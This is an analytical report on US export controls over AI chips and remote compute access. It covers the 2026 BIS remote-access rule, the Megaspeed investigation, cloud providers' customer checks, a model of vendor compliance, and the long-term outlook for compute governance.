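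The Remote Access Security Act, introduced in 2025 by Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, would address renting directly by extending export controls to remote access. Lawler said remote access gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions. The House of Representatives has passed the bill, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). In early December, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, still listed it as forthcoming legislation. A law would give BIS clear power over rentals, and a later administration could not withdraw that power as easily as it could a regulation.

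### Who rents out accelerators

Companies that rent out compute include some of the world's largest and some of its newest. The table groups them by what they know about the person using the chips.

| Type of provider | Examples | Chips | What the provider knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | Mostly Nvidia, plus Trainium at Amazon and TPUs at Google | The account holder, its payments and its use of all the company's sites |
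| Neocloud | CoreWeave, TensorWave, Megaspeed | Mostly Nvidia, with AMD at TensorWave | The tenant, often one of a few large ones on long contracts |
| Reseller | Companies that rent in bulk and rent out again | Whatever the supplier has | The final customer, while the supplier may know only the reseller |
| Marketplace | Vast.ai | Mixed, often in small lots | An account holder, while the machine's owner may know very little |
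| Chinese cloud | Huawei, Alibaba | Ascend and other Chinese chips, plus stocks of Nvidia chips | The customer, but under Chinese law |

No complete count of rented chips exists, but Epoch AI's ownership figures give some idea of the proportions. The five largest operators own 71% of the world's AI compute, Chinese companies own about 5%, and neoclouds, governments and developers own a little under a quarter. These shares don't show how much compute is rented out, because the big operators use much of theirs themselves. Meta, one of the five, is mainly a user.

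A KYC rule that applied only to those five companies would therefore cover most of the compute outside China. Smaller providers are harder to supervise because a new neocloud can have thousands of GPUs running before it has hired anyone to check customers.

Know-your-customer rules are easier to apply to chips that their designers rent out themselves. A customer who wants Trainium has to go to Amazon, so one company knows both where the chips are and who is using them. The same was true of TPUs until Google began selling them. AMD, like Nvidia, sells its accelerators to cloud companies and so doesn't see who uses them. Portable software gives customers more providers to choose from, because their code can run on several kinds of chip.

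### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a Singaporean neocloud that supplies Chinese companies with compute from data centres in South-East Asia. It started in 2015 as 7Road International and changed its name in March 2023. In 2024 its assets rose from $33 million to $3 billion and its revenue from zero to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to company filings described in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026).

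Megaspeed's cash-flow statement is odd for a company growing this fast. The company spent less than $1 million on investments in 2024 and had raised only about $10 million in financing the year before. It must have acquired nearly all of its new assets on credit or through some other arrangement that deferred payment. Anyone deciding whether to sell it more chips would have had good reason to ask who was funding the purchases.

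Renting chips to Chinese companies was legal at the time, but American investigators suspect that chips Nvidia sold to Megaspeed ended up in China. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, American agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department has since taken the lead in a criminal investigation.

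The investigation had therefore been open for at least five months before Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company. President Trump suggested that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, might have held back to protect relations with China.

Singapore's police investigated possible false declarations about purchases of servers. They found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed such offences, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and that it cooperated with the American inspections. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that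 the company has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs. An accurate count could establish whether any chips are missing, but not who had used the others.

### What BIS now requires

BIS released its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect on 19 November.

BIS writes "SI", for super intelligence, where nearly everyone else writes "AI", because of an executive order called *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. Only the name has changed, and nothing in the rule depends on whether a system is smarter than people.

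The first part of the rule controls how data centres use chips. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer an advanced chip if it knows the chip is going to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP (the chip-speed score described earlier) to companies based in China, Macau or another D:5 country. It takes 758 H100s to exceed this threshold. "Knowledge" in American export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking where the chip will go or who will use it. BIS has not banned such rentals outright and will judge licence applications case by case.

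AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes the rule as treating remote access as an export, but strictly speaking the licence is still for the chip. BIS has kept most of its old position that cloud computing is not an export, and instead restricts what a data centre may do with the hardware. The rule can therefore reach a company in Japan with no American owners or customers. It applies to any designer's chips that meet the usual performance tests. BIS has also dropped its normal allowance for foreign products with a small share of American parts, so the rule still covers a server built abroad around a controlled American chip.

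A customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. A Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary is covered even if all its engineers work in Singapore, but an American company's engineers who log in from Shanghai are not.

An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading chips over linked data centres, because BIS counts sites together if they are linked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether BIS might combine them, and whether to separate the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

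The duty also continues after the sale. Suppose a neocloud bought its GPUs for Japanese customers, then takes on a large Chinese tenant two years later. It needs a licence for the change of use, even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Without one, they must stop or "face future export restrictions", so the stated penalty is losing access to new American chips. Suppliers have until 21 December 2026 to complete shipments that were already on their way when the rule took effect.

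BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products for shoppers or videos for social media users, because it does not think they pose the same threat. The exemption could be large, since ByteDance and Alibaba run some of the biggest such systems in the world. It is also difficult to police, because the same GPUs can rank videos one week and train a language model the next, and an operator that keeps no workload records has to rely on its tenant to say how the GPUs are being used.

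### Licences for five countries

The second part of the rule now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt as long as the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

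The table shows how both parts of the rule apply to six imaginary data centres that want new chips. None of their customers uses the chips for a recommender system.

| Location | Owner | Compute provided to Chinese companies | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | American | None | No, but the exporter must report |
| Malaysia | Malaysian | None | Yes, because of the country |
| Malaysia | American | 20 million TPP | Yes, because of the customers |
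| Japan | Japanese | 10 million TPP | No |
| Japan | Japanese | 20 million TPP | Yes, because of the customers |
| United States | Chinese | 20 million TPP | No |

The first two rows show an advantage for American companies. Microsoft can expand in Malaysia by having its suppliers file reports, while a Malaysian neocloud has to wait for a licence. Over time this should move business towards the big American clouds, which are easier for BIS to supervise, and leave fewer independent providers in countries like Malaysia.

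The last row is there because chips that stay in the United States need no export licence. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in America and use them from abroad. American authorities could inspect such a site much more easily than one in Johor, but the rule doesn't limit how much compute the site supplies.

Trade statistics support the choice of at least some of the five countries. China records the country where a server was made, while Taiwan records the country it ships to. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. Much of the equipment behind this gap must reach China through third countries. Nanos and colleagues think a good part of it is AI servers, because machines arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each. They estimate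 the value at $11 billion or more in 2026.

The trade category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to export, so the figures are not a reliable count of smuggled chips. But such a high average price is hard to explain unless AI hardware makes up a large share of the trade. Nanos and colleagues also believe that the largest source is re-exports from the United States itself, which licences for five other countries would not cover.

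### Chip sellers go further than the law

Before the rule, Nvidia required its cloud partners to keep at least 51% of their capacity for non-Chinese customers, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). A percentage limit does little to restrict a big provider. A neocloud with 100,000 H100s could have rented 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, about 65 times the amount that now requires a licence.

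Two people told CNBC that, within a week of the rule taking effect, companies selling Nvidia's chips were telling neoclouds they would supply no GPUs if any of the capacity was for Chinese customers (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). BIS would have allowed rentals below 12,000,000 TPP without a licence. A seller who cannot see a neocloud's customer list presumably finds it safer to rule out all Chinese customers than to rely on the neocloud to calculate whether its rentals stay below that threshold.

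Other companies also pulled back. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to the four South-East Asian countries, and banks paused loans for related projects. Thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips came up for sale, many originally meant for data centres with Chinese tenants, and the rental price of a B300 fell about 7% in a month. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled by early December.

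These reactions affected neoclouds that BIS could hardly have inspected one by one, because all of them needed new chips from the same few sellers. But rental prices outside China fell while B300 servers were selling for around $2.8 million on the Chinese black market. The rule has widened the gap between the two markets, which makes it more profitable to smuggle a server that can no longer cover its costs in Johor.

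### One customer, three providers

Suppose a company with a parent in Shanghai wants 30 million TPP of compute for language models, two and a half times the threshold. It rents about 630 H100s, a third of the total, from a Japanese neocloud. It gets another third, 270 of Google's TPU7x chips, from a large cloud company in Germany. The rest comes from a British reseller, which rents 480 of AMD's MI325X chips from a data centre. The company tells all three suppliers the truth about its parent, and none of them has any other Chinese customers.

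| Who | What they can see | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese neocloud | The customer, its parent and 10 million TPP | The other two contracts |
| Large cloud company | The same, and any other sites of its own that the customer uses | The other two contracts |
| British reseller | The customer, its parent and 10 million TPP | The other two contracts |
| Data centre behind the reseller | The reseller's account and how busy the chips are | The final customer, unless the reseller names it |
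| BIS | Exports that needed a licence or a report | All three rentals |

Nobody in the example has broken the rule, because each data centre provides less than 12,000,000 TPP. No one applies for a licence, so BIS doesn't learn that the rentals exist. BIS could easily add up the three amounts, but no one has to report them.

How much this matters depends on what the customer wants to do. H100s totalling 30 million TPP, if linked together, could perform 10²⁵ training operations in about five months, at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation. A third of them would take about 15 months. Connections between separate companies' data centres are too slow for ordinary training methods, so dividing the chips among them greatly hinders a large training run. It has little effect on serving users, generating training data or running many small experiments, because each site can work alone. A threshold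 for each data centre is therefore a reasonable control on training but a weak one on inference, and it would become weaker if training across distant sites became practical.

It is less clear how to count compute within a single building. BIS's summary refers to compute for "companies" based in China, while a later passage refers to compute for "an entity". A data centre with two Chinese tenants using 8 million TPP each is over the threshold if their compute is added together, as on the first reading, but not if each tenant is counted separately, as on the second. Morrison Foerster says the threshold and the way BIS adds up compute are key issues for the industry to consider raising in public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

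A reporting duty that began well below the licensing threshold would deal with most of this. For example, every provider could be required to report any Chinese-owned customer with more than 1 million TPP, or about 63 H100s, and BIS could total the reports by customer. Additional providers would give BIS more reports to total, but wouldn't create a new kind of problem. American banks already report large cash transactions to a central office, which can see patterns that no single bank can. But foreign providers would have to send their customers' details to BIS, which their own governments might forbid.

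### When the company register is misleading

A provider can look up where a customer has its headquarters but may learn little from that about who controls it. Megaspeed's filings, for example, list its owner as Swiftdata, a company registered in Singapore in October 2023, and the same two Singaporean citizens as the only officers of both firms. According to those filings, Megaspeed is a Singaporean company with a Singaporean parent.

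The people who control a company can be even harder to identify. According to media reports, Alice Huang stepped down as managing director in late 2023. But the American authorities describe her as chief executive in June 2025, and Singapore's government says she had been one of the company's key controllers. A chip seller that relied on the list of officers would have missed one of the most important people in the business.

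BIS tells data centres, chip exporters and foundries to look for direct and indirect ownership or control by anyone in a D:5 country, which takes more than checking a company register. But licensing depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, so the checks may reveal a Chinese minority investor in a customer that doesn't count as Chinese. Many Chinese companies have also moved their headquarters to Singapore to reduce the risks of the trade dispute, a practice known as "Singapore-washing". Some have really moved while others have changed little except their address, and a small neocloud would struggle to tell which is which.

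### Enforcement outside the United States

Singapore says it does not enforce "unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", but it does act against fraud under its own laws. That is why its police looked at whether someone had made false declarations about servers. If Megaspeed had declared everything truthfully and broken only an American rule, Singapore might have had no case to investigate.

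BIS has to persuade other governments to cooperate or penalize them for refusing. It has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a lower standing in the American export system. Using such heavy penalties against Singapore over one neocloud's customers would strain a relationship that American agents needed to inspect Megaspeed.

The threat to withhold future chips acts directly on the operator, and it works best on a neocloud that plans to keep growing. An operator content with its current GPUs can keep serving a Chinese tenant for years unless BIS discovers and proves the arrangement. H100s bought in 2024 will still be useful for inference well after the February deadline.

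An operator that uses only Huawei's chips has even less to lose. BIS claims that its rules already cover the Ascend, but it can't rely on Huawei to stop selling to a data centre in Thailand, and Huawei's cloud division can rent Ascends to customers in China without seeking US permission. For now, the shortage of Ascends prevents much of the trade that the law can't.

### Objections and replies

Critics have questioned how the government made the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. Stan reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations responded, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS therefore has to interpret and enforce definitions it did not write.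 It also invited comments only after those definitions had taken effect.

The legal objection concerns data centres that served Chinese companies before the rule. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about them "significant but contestable". BIS told the industry in 2009 and 2014 that its regulations did not cover cloud computing, so operators who relied on that advice have a strong argument that they did nothing wrong. The objection is much weaker against the new licence requirements, which BIS published before they took effect.

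Neoclouds and their lenders object on commercial grounds. The neoclouds signed contracts that were legal at the time, borrowed money to buy GPUs and now have 90 days to get a licence or replace their tenants. Asian data centres have started looking for American customers, but the fall in rental prices suggests that they won't find enough of them at the old rates. China has threatened countermeasures, which could affect American companies that aren't involved in renting chips.

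Supporters reply that the rule only makes existing policy consistent. BIS already required a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company, whatever the destination country, and calls the new control "a logical extension". Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, defended it as a way to close off indirect access through smuggling and foreign data centres. This defence is stronger against the complaint that the policy is new than against the complaint about timing, because the US government had known about the gap since at least 2024 and could have warned operators before they installed chips for Chinese tenants.

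## Whether more suppliers weaken control or spread it across more firms

A customer that splits its compute rentals among three providers can stay below the licensing threshold at each. Similarly, a buyer that one chip vendor turns away may find another that accepts its order. How much this weakens control depends on how much compute each supplier has, how carefully it checks customers, and how easily customers can switch suppliers.

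### A model of coverage

coverage = sum over all suppliers of (market share × compliance)

A supplier's compliance here means the share of the forbidden orders it receives that it refuses. Coverage is the share refused across the whole market, assuming barred customers approach suppliers in proportion to each supplier's size.

Suppose the market supplies 100 units of compute a year, and customers barred by law want 10 of them. If a single vendor catches 90% of forbidden orders, coverage is 90% and the barred customers get 1 unit. Coverage is also 90% with five equally careful vendors under the same law, however they divide the market. If a vendor outside the law then enters, turns nobody away and takes 3% of the market, about Huawei's share at the end of 2025, coverage falls only to 87% (0.97 × 0.9). So far the model supports the view that diversity spreads control across more firms without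 weakening it much.

But barred customers look for suppliers that will sell to them. If one applies to five vendors in turn, and each independently has a 90% chance of refusing, all five will refuse it only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Barred customers then get 4.1 units instead of 1. A vendor not bound by the law would sell them its whole output of 3 units, and they would get 41% of the other 7 from the remaining vendors, for a total of 5.9.

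The last three columns of the table show how many of their 10 units the barred customers get. In the final column, vendors tell one another whom they have refused, so each customer has only one chance and tries the least careful vendor first.

| Market | Coverage | Customers don't move | Customers try every vendor | Vendors share refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vendor at 90% | 90% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
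| Five vendors at 90% | 90% | 1.0 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Four vendors at 90%, and one at 50% with 5% of the market | 88% | 1.2 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Five vendors at 90%, and one outside the law with 3% of the market | 87% | 1.3 | 5.9 | 3.7 |

Coverage hardly changes from row to row, but the amount that barred customers get varies nearly sevenfold. If vendors share their refusals, five careful vendors block barred customers as well as one does. Sharing helps much less when one vendor is careless, because barred customers try that vendor first. A regulator would therefore also need to set a minimum standard for checks. Neither sharing nor a minimum standard affects the vendor the law doesn't cover, which supplies most of the 3.7 units in the last row.

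How easily customers can switch chSuppliers depends largely on how portable their software is. TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) reports that Reactor, an AI infrastructure start-up, got a model running on Trainium within a couple of months, with help from a few Amazon employees and many AI agents. A delay of that length would not deter a company facing a permanent ban.

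The model makes a single vendor look more effective at control than it is, because a refused customer can try again through a front company. Five independent applications to one vendor are as likely to succeed as one application to each of five vendors. The smuggling of Nvidia's chips shows that customers do this on a large scale.

The compliance rates are invented, and real ones would be hard to measure because regulators can't count evasion they don't detect. The result for the vendor outside the law also depends heavily on that vendor's size. If its share grew from 3% to 10%, it could supply everything the barred customers wanted, although coverage would still be 81%.

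### Concentration in design, manufacturing and memory

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding the results. This index is 1 for a monopoly and 0.2 for five equal companies. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same concentration.

The chip design index uses Voronoi's shipment figures for five designers. The index for all foundry work uses the market shares TrendForce reported for the five largest foundries in the second quarter of 2026. The HBM index uses revenue shares for the same quarter from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). The table also includes a narrower foundry index, based on how the five designers' compute is split between TSMC and Huawei's separate supply chain.

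| Layer | Index | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Foundry, all kinds of chip | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| Foundry, the five designers' accelerators | 0.94 | 1.1 |
| HBM | 0.39 | 2.6 |

If five American designers had equal shares and all used TSMC, the design index would be 0.2 and the foundry index would be 1. A regulator would have to deal with five designers but could still stop all their production at one foundry.

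A barred customer needs only one chip designer to accept its order. A company that designs its own accelerator still needs both a foundry and a memory supplier, so it has to get past the controls on each. If every check independently stops 70% of forbidden orders, a customer that can try three designers succeeds 66% of the time, while one that has to pass three successive checks succeeds less than 3% of the time. Adding suppliers at one layer therefore weakens governance much less if the controls at other layers hold.

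The index doesn't measure how quickly anyone could replace a company. HBM is the least concentrated of the three layers, but its makers are harder to replace than a chip designer. HBM is also becoming less concentrated. Samsung's share rose from 15% to 33% in a year, with most of the gain coming from SK Hynix, and the index fell from 0.48 to 0.39. This made little difference to export controls, since both companies are South Korean and subject to the same American rule.

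The index also doesn't account for which law applies to each company. If CXMT took 5% of the HBM market from the three leaders in proportion to their size, the index would fall by less than 0.04, a smaller change than the past year's, but China would have a substantial supply of memory that Washington could not cut off. A regulator should therefore look at both the index and how much compute suppliers outside its control could support at each layer.

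### Companies that design chips, run clouds and build models

Google and Amazon each design accelerators, rent them out and train their own models on them. Chips that stay with their designer are harder to smuggle, and the designer knows who is renting them. Google can also see how long each job runs on the TPUs in its cloud.

These companies would be reporting on themselves, which makes their reports harder to check. When OpenAI trains a model on Microsoft's machines, a regulator can compare the records of two companies. But Google designs the TPUs, keeps the logs and benefits from the result when it trains Gemini in its own data centres, so the regulator has no second company's records to compare.

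A regulator could check some of Google's figures against outside evidence. Broadcom knows how many TPUs it has shipped, TSMC knows how many wafers it has processed, and an electricity company knows how much power a site uses. The regulator could use these figures to estimate how many chips Google has and how busy they are. Enforcing a rule on training would still require workload records or visits from inspectors.

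Google also competes with some of its customers, including Anthropic. If a law required Google to report in detail on its customers' training, Google would have a legal reason to examine a competitor's work. Sastry and colleagues include leaks of sensitive commercial information among the risks of compute governance. This risk would be smaller if Google reported only chip-hours and Anthropic described the training run directly to the regulator.

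Chip allocation creates another conflict of interest. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July 2026 that the company's first priority was to reserve what it needed to compete at the frontier. That is ordinary business, but if a regulator relied on Google to decide which outside customers were too risky, it could not easily tell whether Google had refused a customer out of caution or self-interest.

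### Google and Amazon start selling chips

Google is giving up some of the advantages of keeping its chips. In the second quarter of 2026, it delivered TPUs to customers' own data centres for the first time. It did not name the buyers. Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker* reports that Google expects to book most of the revenue from its existing agreements in 2027. Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak estimated in August that outright TPU sales could reach $84 billion that year, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*.

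Google now rents out TPUs through its cloud, sells TPU systems to companies such as Anthropic, and supplies them to a cloud joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone. By October it had more than 100 significant TPU customers and had agreed to offer TPU systems through Oracle and the infrastructure company Crux AI (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*).

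These arrangements affect control differently. A sale to Anthropic moves chips from one large American company to another, and the regulator can ask the new owner for the records. If a company like Oracle installs TPUs and rents them to its own customers, Google may lose track of who uses them, as Nvidia does when it supplies a neocloud. Public statistics on chip ownership will also become less reliable. Epoch AI has so far counted every TPU as Google's and plans to reconsider as outside sales begin.

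If Google supplies 21.6% of the world's new compute and a quarter of it goes to outside data centres, where compliance is 70% instead of 95%, coverage in the model falls by just over one percentage point. The larger risk is that barred customers would seek out those data centres.

TPUs may be harder to divert than ordinary GPU servers. Google sells them as complete systems with their own compilers and optical networking, so a smuggler would need much more than the chips. Neoclouds have also been slow to adopt TPUs. Gardizy's *Nebius, Lambda and CoreWeave Say ‘No’ to TPUs Amid Google’s Push* reports that senior executives at the three companies turned them down. Google's sales could therefore remain concentrated among large, well-known buyers for some time.

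Amazon is following Google. Chen (2026) reports in *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, suggested on a summer results call that the company might sell Trainium chips to data centres it does not run. It now plans to ship complete systems from late 2027. TechSpot reports that Amazon's engineers are testing Trainium with different networking equipment. Supporting other equipment would suit more buyers, but it could remove a useful place for monitoring, because Amazon puts much of its security in its own network cards.

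Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's chip work, told Bloomberg that the main challenge would be getting enough supply from TSMC. Amazon's entry will therefore add a chip designer for customers to choose from, but no new foundry.

### Bargaining with one vendor or several

A dominant vendor can negotiate with a government on its own. Nvidia opposed the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS then abandoned, and much of the administration's policy came to reflect Jensen Huang's arguments for selling chips to China. Nvidia was only one influence on these decisions, but no other chip designer had comparable access or as much revenue at stake. The government also benefited from dealing with one company, because it could restrict the H20 with a single letter.

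A regulator that relies on one vendor is vulnerable if cooperation breaks down. If a vendor with 65% of the market let its compliance slip from 90% to 50%, coverage would fall by 26 percentage points. The same lapse by a vendor with 20% would reduce coverage by 8 points. But having more vendors makes it more likely that at least one will be careless, and barred customers need only one careless vendor to buy from.

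Having several vendors also lets a regulator check the industry's claims. If Nvidia said a tracking method was impossible and AMD was already selling it, officials would know that Nvidia was wrong. Vendors that had paid for such a system might even support making it compulsory, since their competitors would then face the same cost. However, officials would have to agree on technical formats with every company.

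Competition could also weaken checks if vendors loosened them to win customers. Large buyers already use rivalry among chipmakers to get better prices, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted when Meta was reportedly negotiating for TPUs. A buyer might try to bargain over reporting duties in the same way. This is less likely during a shortage, when a vendor that lost a suspicious order could sell the chips to someone else. According to TrendForce, TSMC's 3-nanometre and 5/4-nanometre lines were fully booked in the second quarter of 2026. Vendors would be more tempted to loosen checks if supply caught up with demand.

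Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes a broader political case for diversity. It calls American policy erratic and argues that allied countries should be careful about depending on AI infrastructure they don't control. It favours spreading infrastructure among like-minded states, because a system is harder to circumvent or corrupt if no single actor controls every layer. This would protect the allies from sudden policy changes in Washington, but they would have to enforce similar rules, since customers could look for the most lenient country just as they look for the most lenient vendor.

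### How long can compute governance last?

Many predictions that compute governance will weaken are based mainly on factors other than the number of chip suppliers. Chatham House calls the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint outdated, citing smuggling, more efficient algorithms and the growing importance of using smaller models throughout the economy. Sastry and colleagues, who generally favour governing compute, had already listed algorithmic progress and specialised low-compute models among its limits.

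More efficient algorithms let developers reach the same performance with fewer operations. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halved every year. A model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2029, and a law with a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ would no longer cover it. Regulators could lower the threshold, but each reduction would bring more developers and smaller clusters under the law.

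Chatham House cites DeepSeek, which released a competitive model priced far below those of its American rivals. This is good evidence that restricted developers can catch up with existing models, but weaker evidence that compute no longer matters. DeepSeek still appears to pretrain on Nvidia chips and has said that a shortage of compute limited its service. Companies with more chips can also use efficient methods to train stronger models. Controls can therefore preserve a lead even if they cannot keep a particular ability out of reach for long.

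Distributed training could also weaken control by dividing one training run among several sites. In the earlier example of a model with 50 billion weights, the corrections at each step came to 100 gigabytes, which would take 80 seconds to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. If the calculations in each step took 10 seconds, the sites would spend most of their time waiting. If they exchanged corrections only once every 500 steps, waiting would take up less than 2% of their time. But the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the developer may need more steps to get the same result.

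If such methods worked well enough, ten sites with 5,000 H100s each could together perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months, assuming 16-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation and no losses from communication. Each site would be small enough to go unnoticed in satellite images. But the developer would still have to obtain 50,000 H100s, so controls on sales would still matter after controls based on visible data centres had begun to fail. Barnett and Scher think visibility is probably high today because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips. They warn that this could change, and include the viability of compute governance among the questions researchers still need to answer.

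The table separates these pressures from hardware diversity by asking whether each would exist if every accelerator still came from Nvidia.

| Pressure | What it weakens most | Would it exist with only Nvidia? |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient algorithms | Thresholds on training operations | Yes |
| Specialised models that need little compute | Controls aimed at large clusters | Yes |
| Distributed training | Detection of sites and limits on each site | Yes |
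| Smuggling | Export controls | Yes |
| A supply chain outside American control | Power to refuse chips | No |
| Easy movement between vendors | Any rule that one vendor applies less strictly | No |

The main argument that compute governance will last is that frontier models will keep requiring large numbers of chips. Sastry and colleagues argue that they will, because performance improves predictably as developers use more compute. Forecasts of Chinese chip output also suggest that the gap in supply will remain wide for several years.

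Chip supply could become more important. Epoch AI finds that the leading developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the total by taking a larger share. Once they use most of the available compute, their growth will depend on how many new chips the industry makes, and annual spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion. Foundries and memory makers would then have more influence over the pace of frontier development, whichever companies designed the chips.

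The two sides differ less on policy than in their forecasts. Chatham House wants governments to combine export controls with compute thresholds, checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud, and limits on the queries people can run. The thresholds and cloud checks are themselves compute governance. Combining these measures makes evasion harder because a customer has to get past all of them, but they are less independent than they seem if one change of government can remove several at once.

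Hardware diversity can still make the other pressures worse. Sites in a distributed run exchange weight updates rather than low-level code, so in principle one site could use Nvidia chips and another Ascend chips, as long as engineers kept the calculations consistent. A developer could then combine small supplies of chips from several vendors, none of which would recognise that it was supplying part of a large cluster. More efficient algorithms would make this easier by reducing the number of chips the developer needed.
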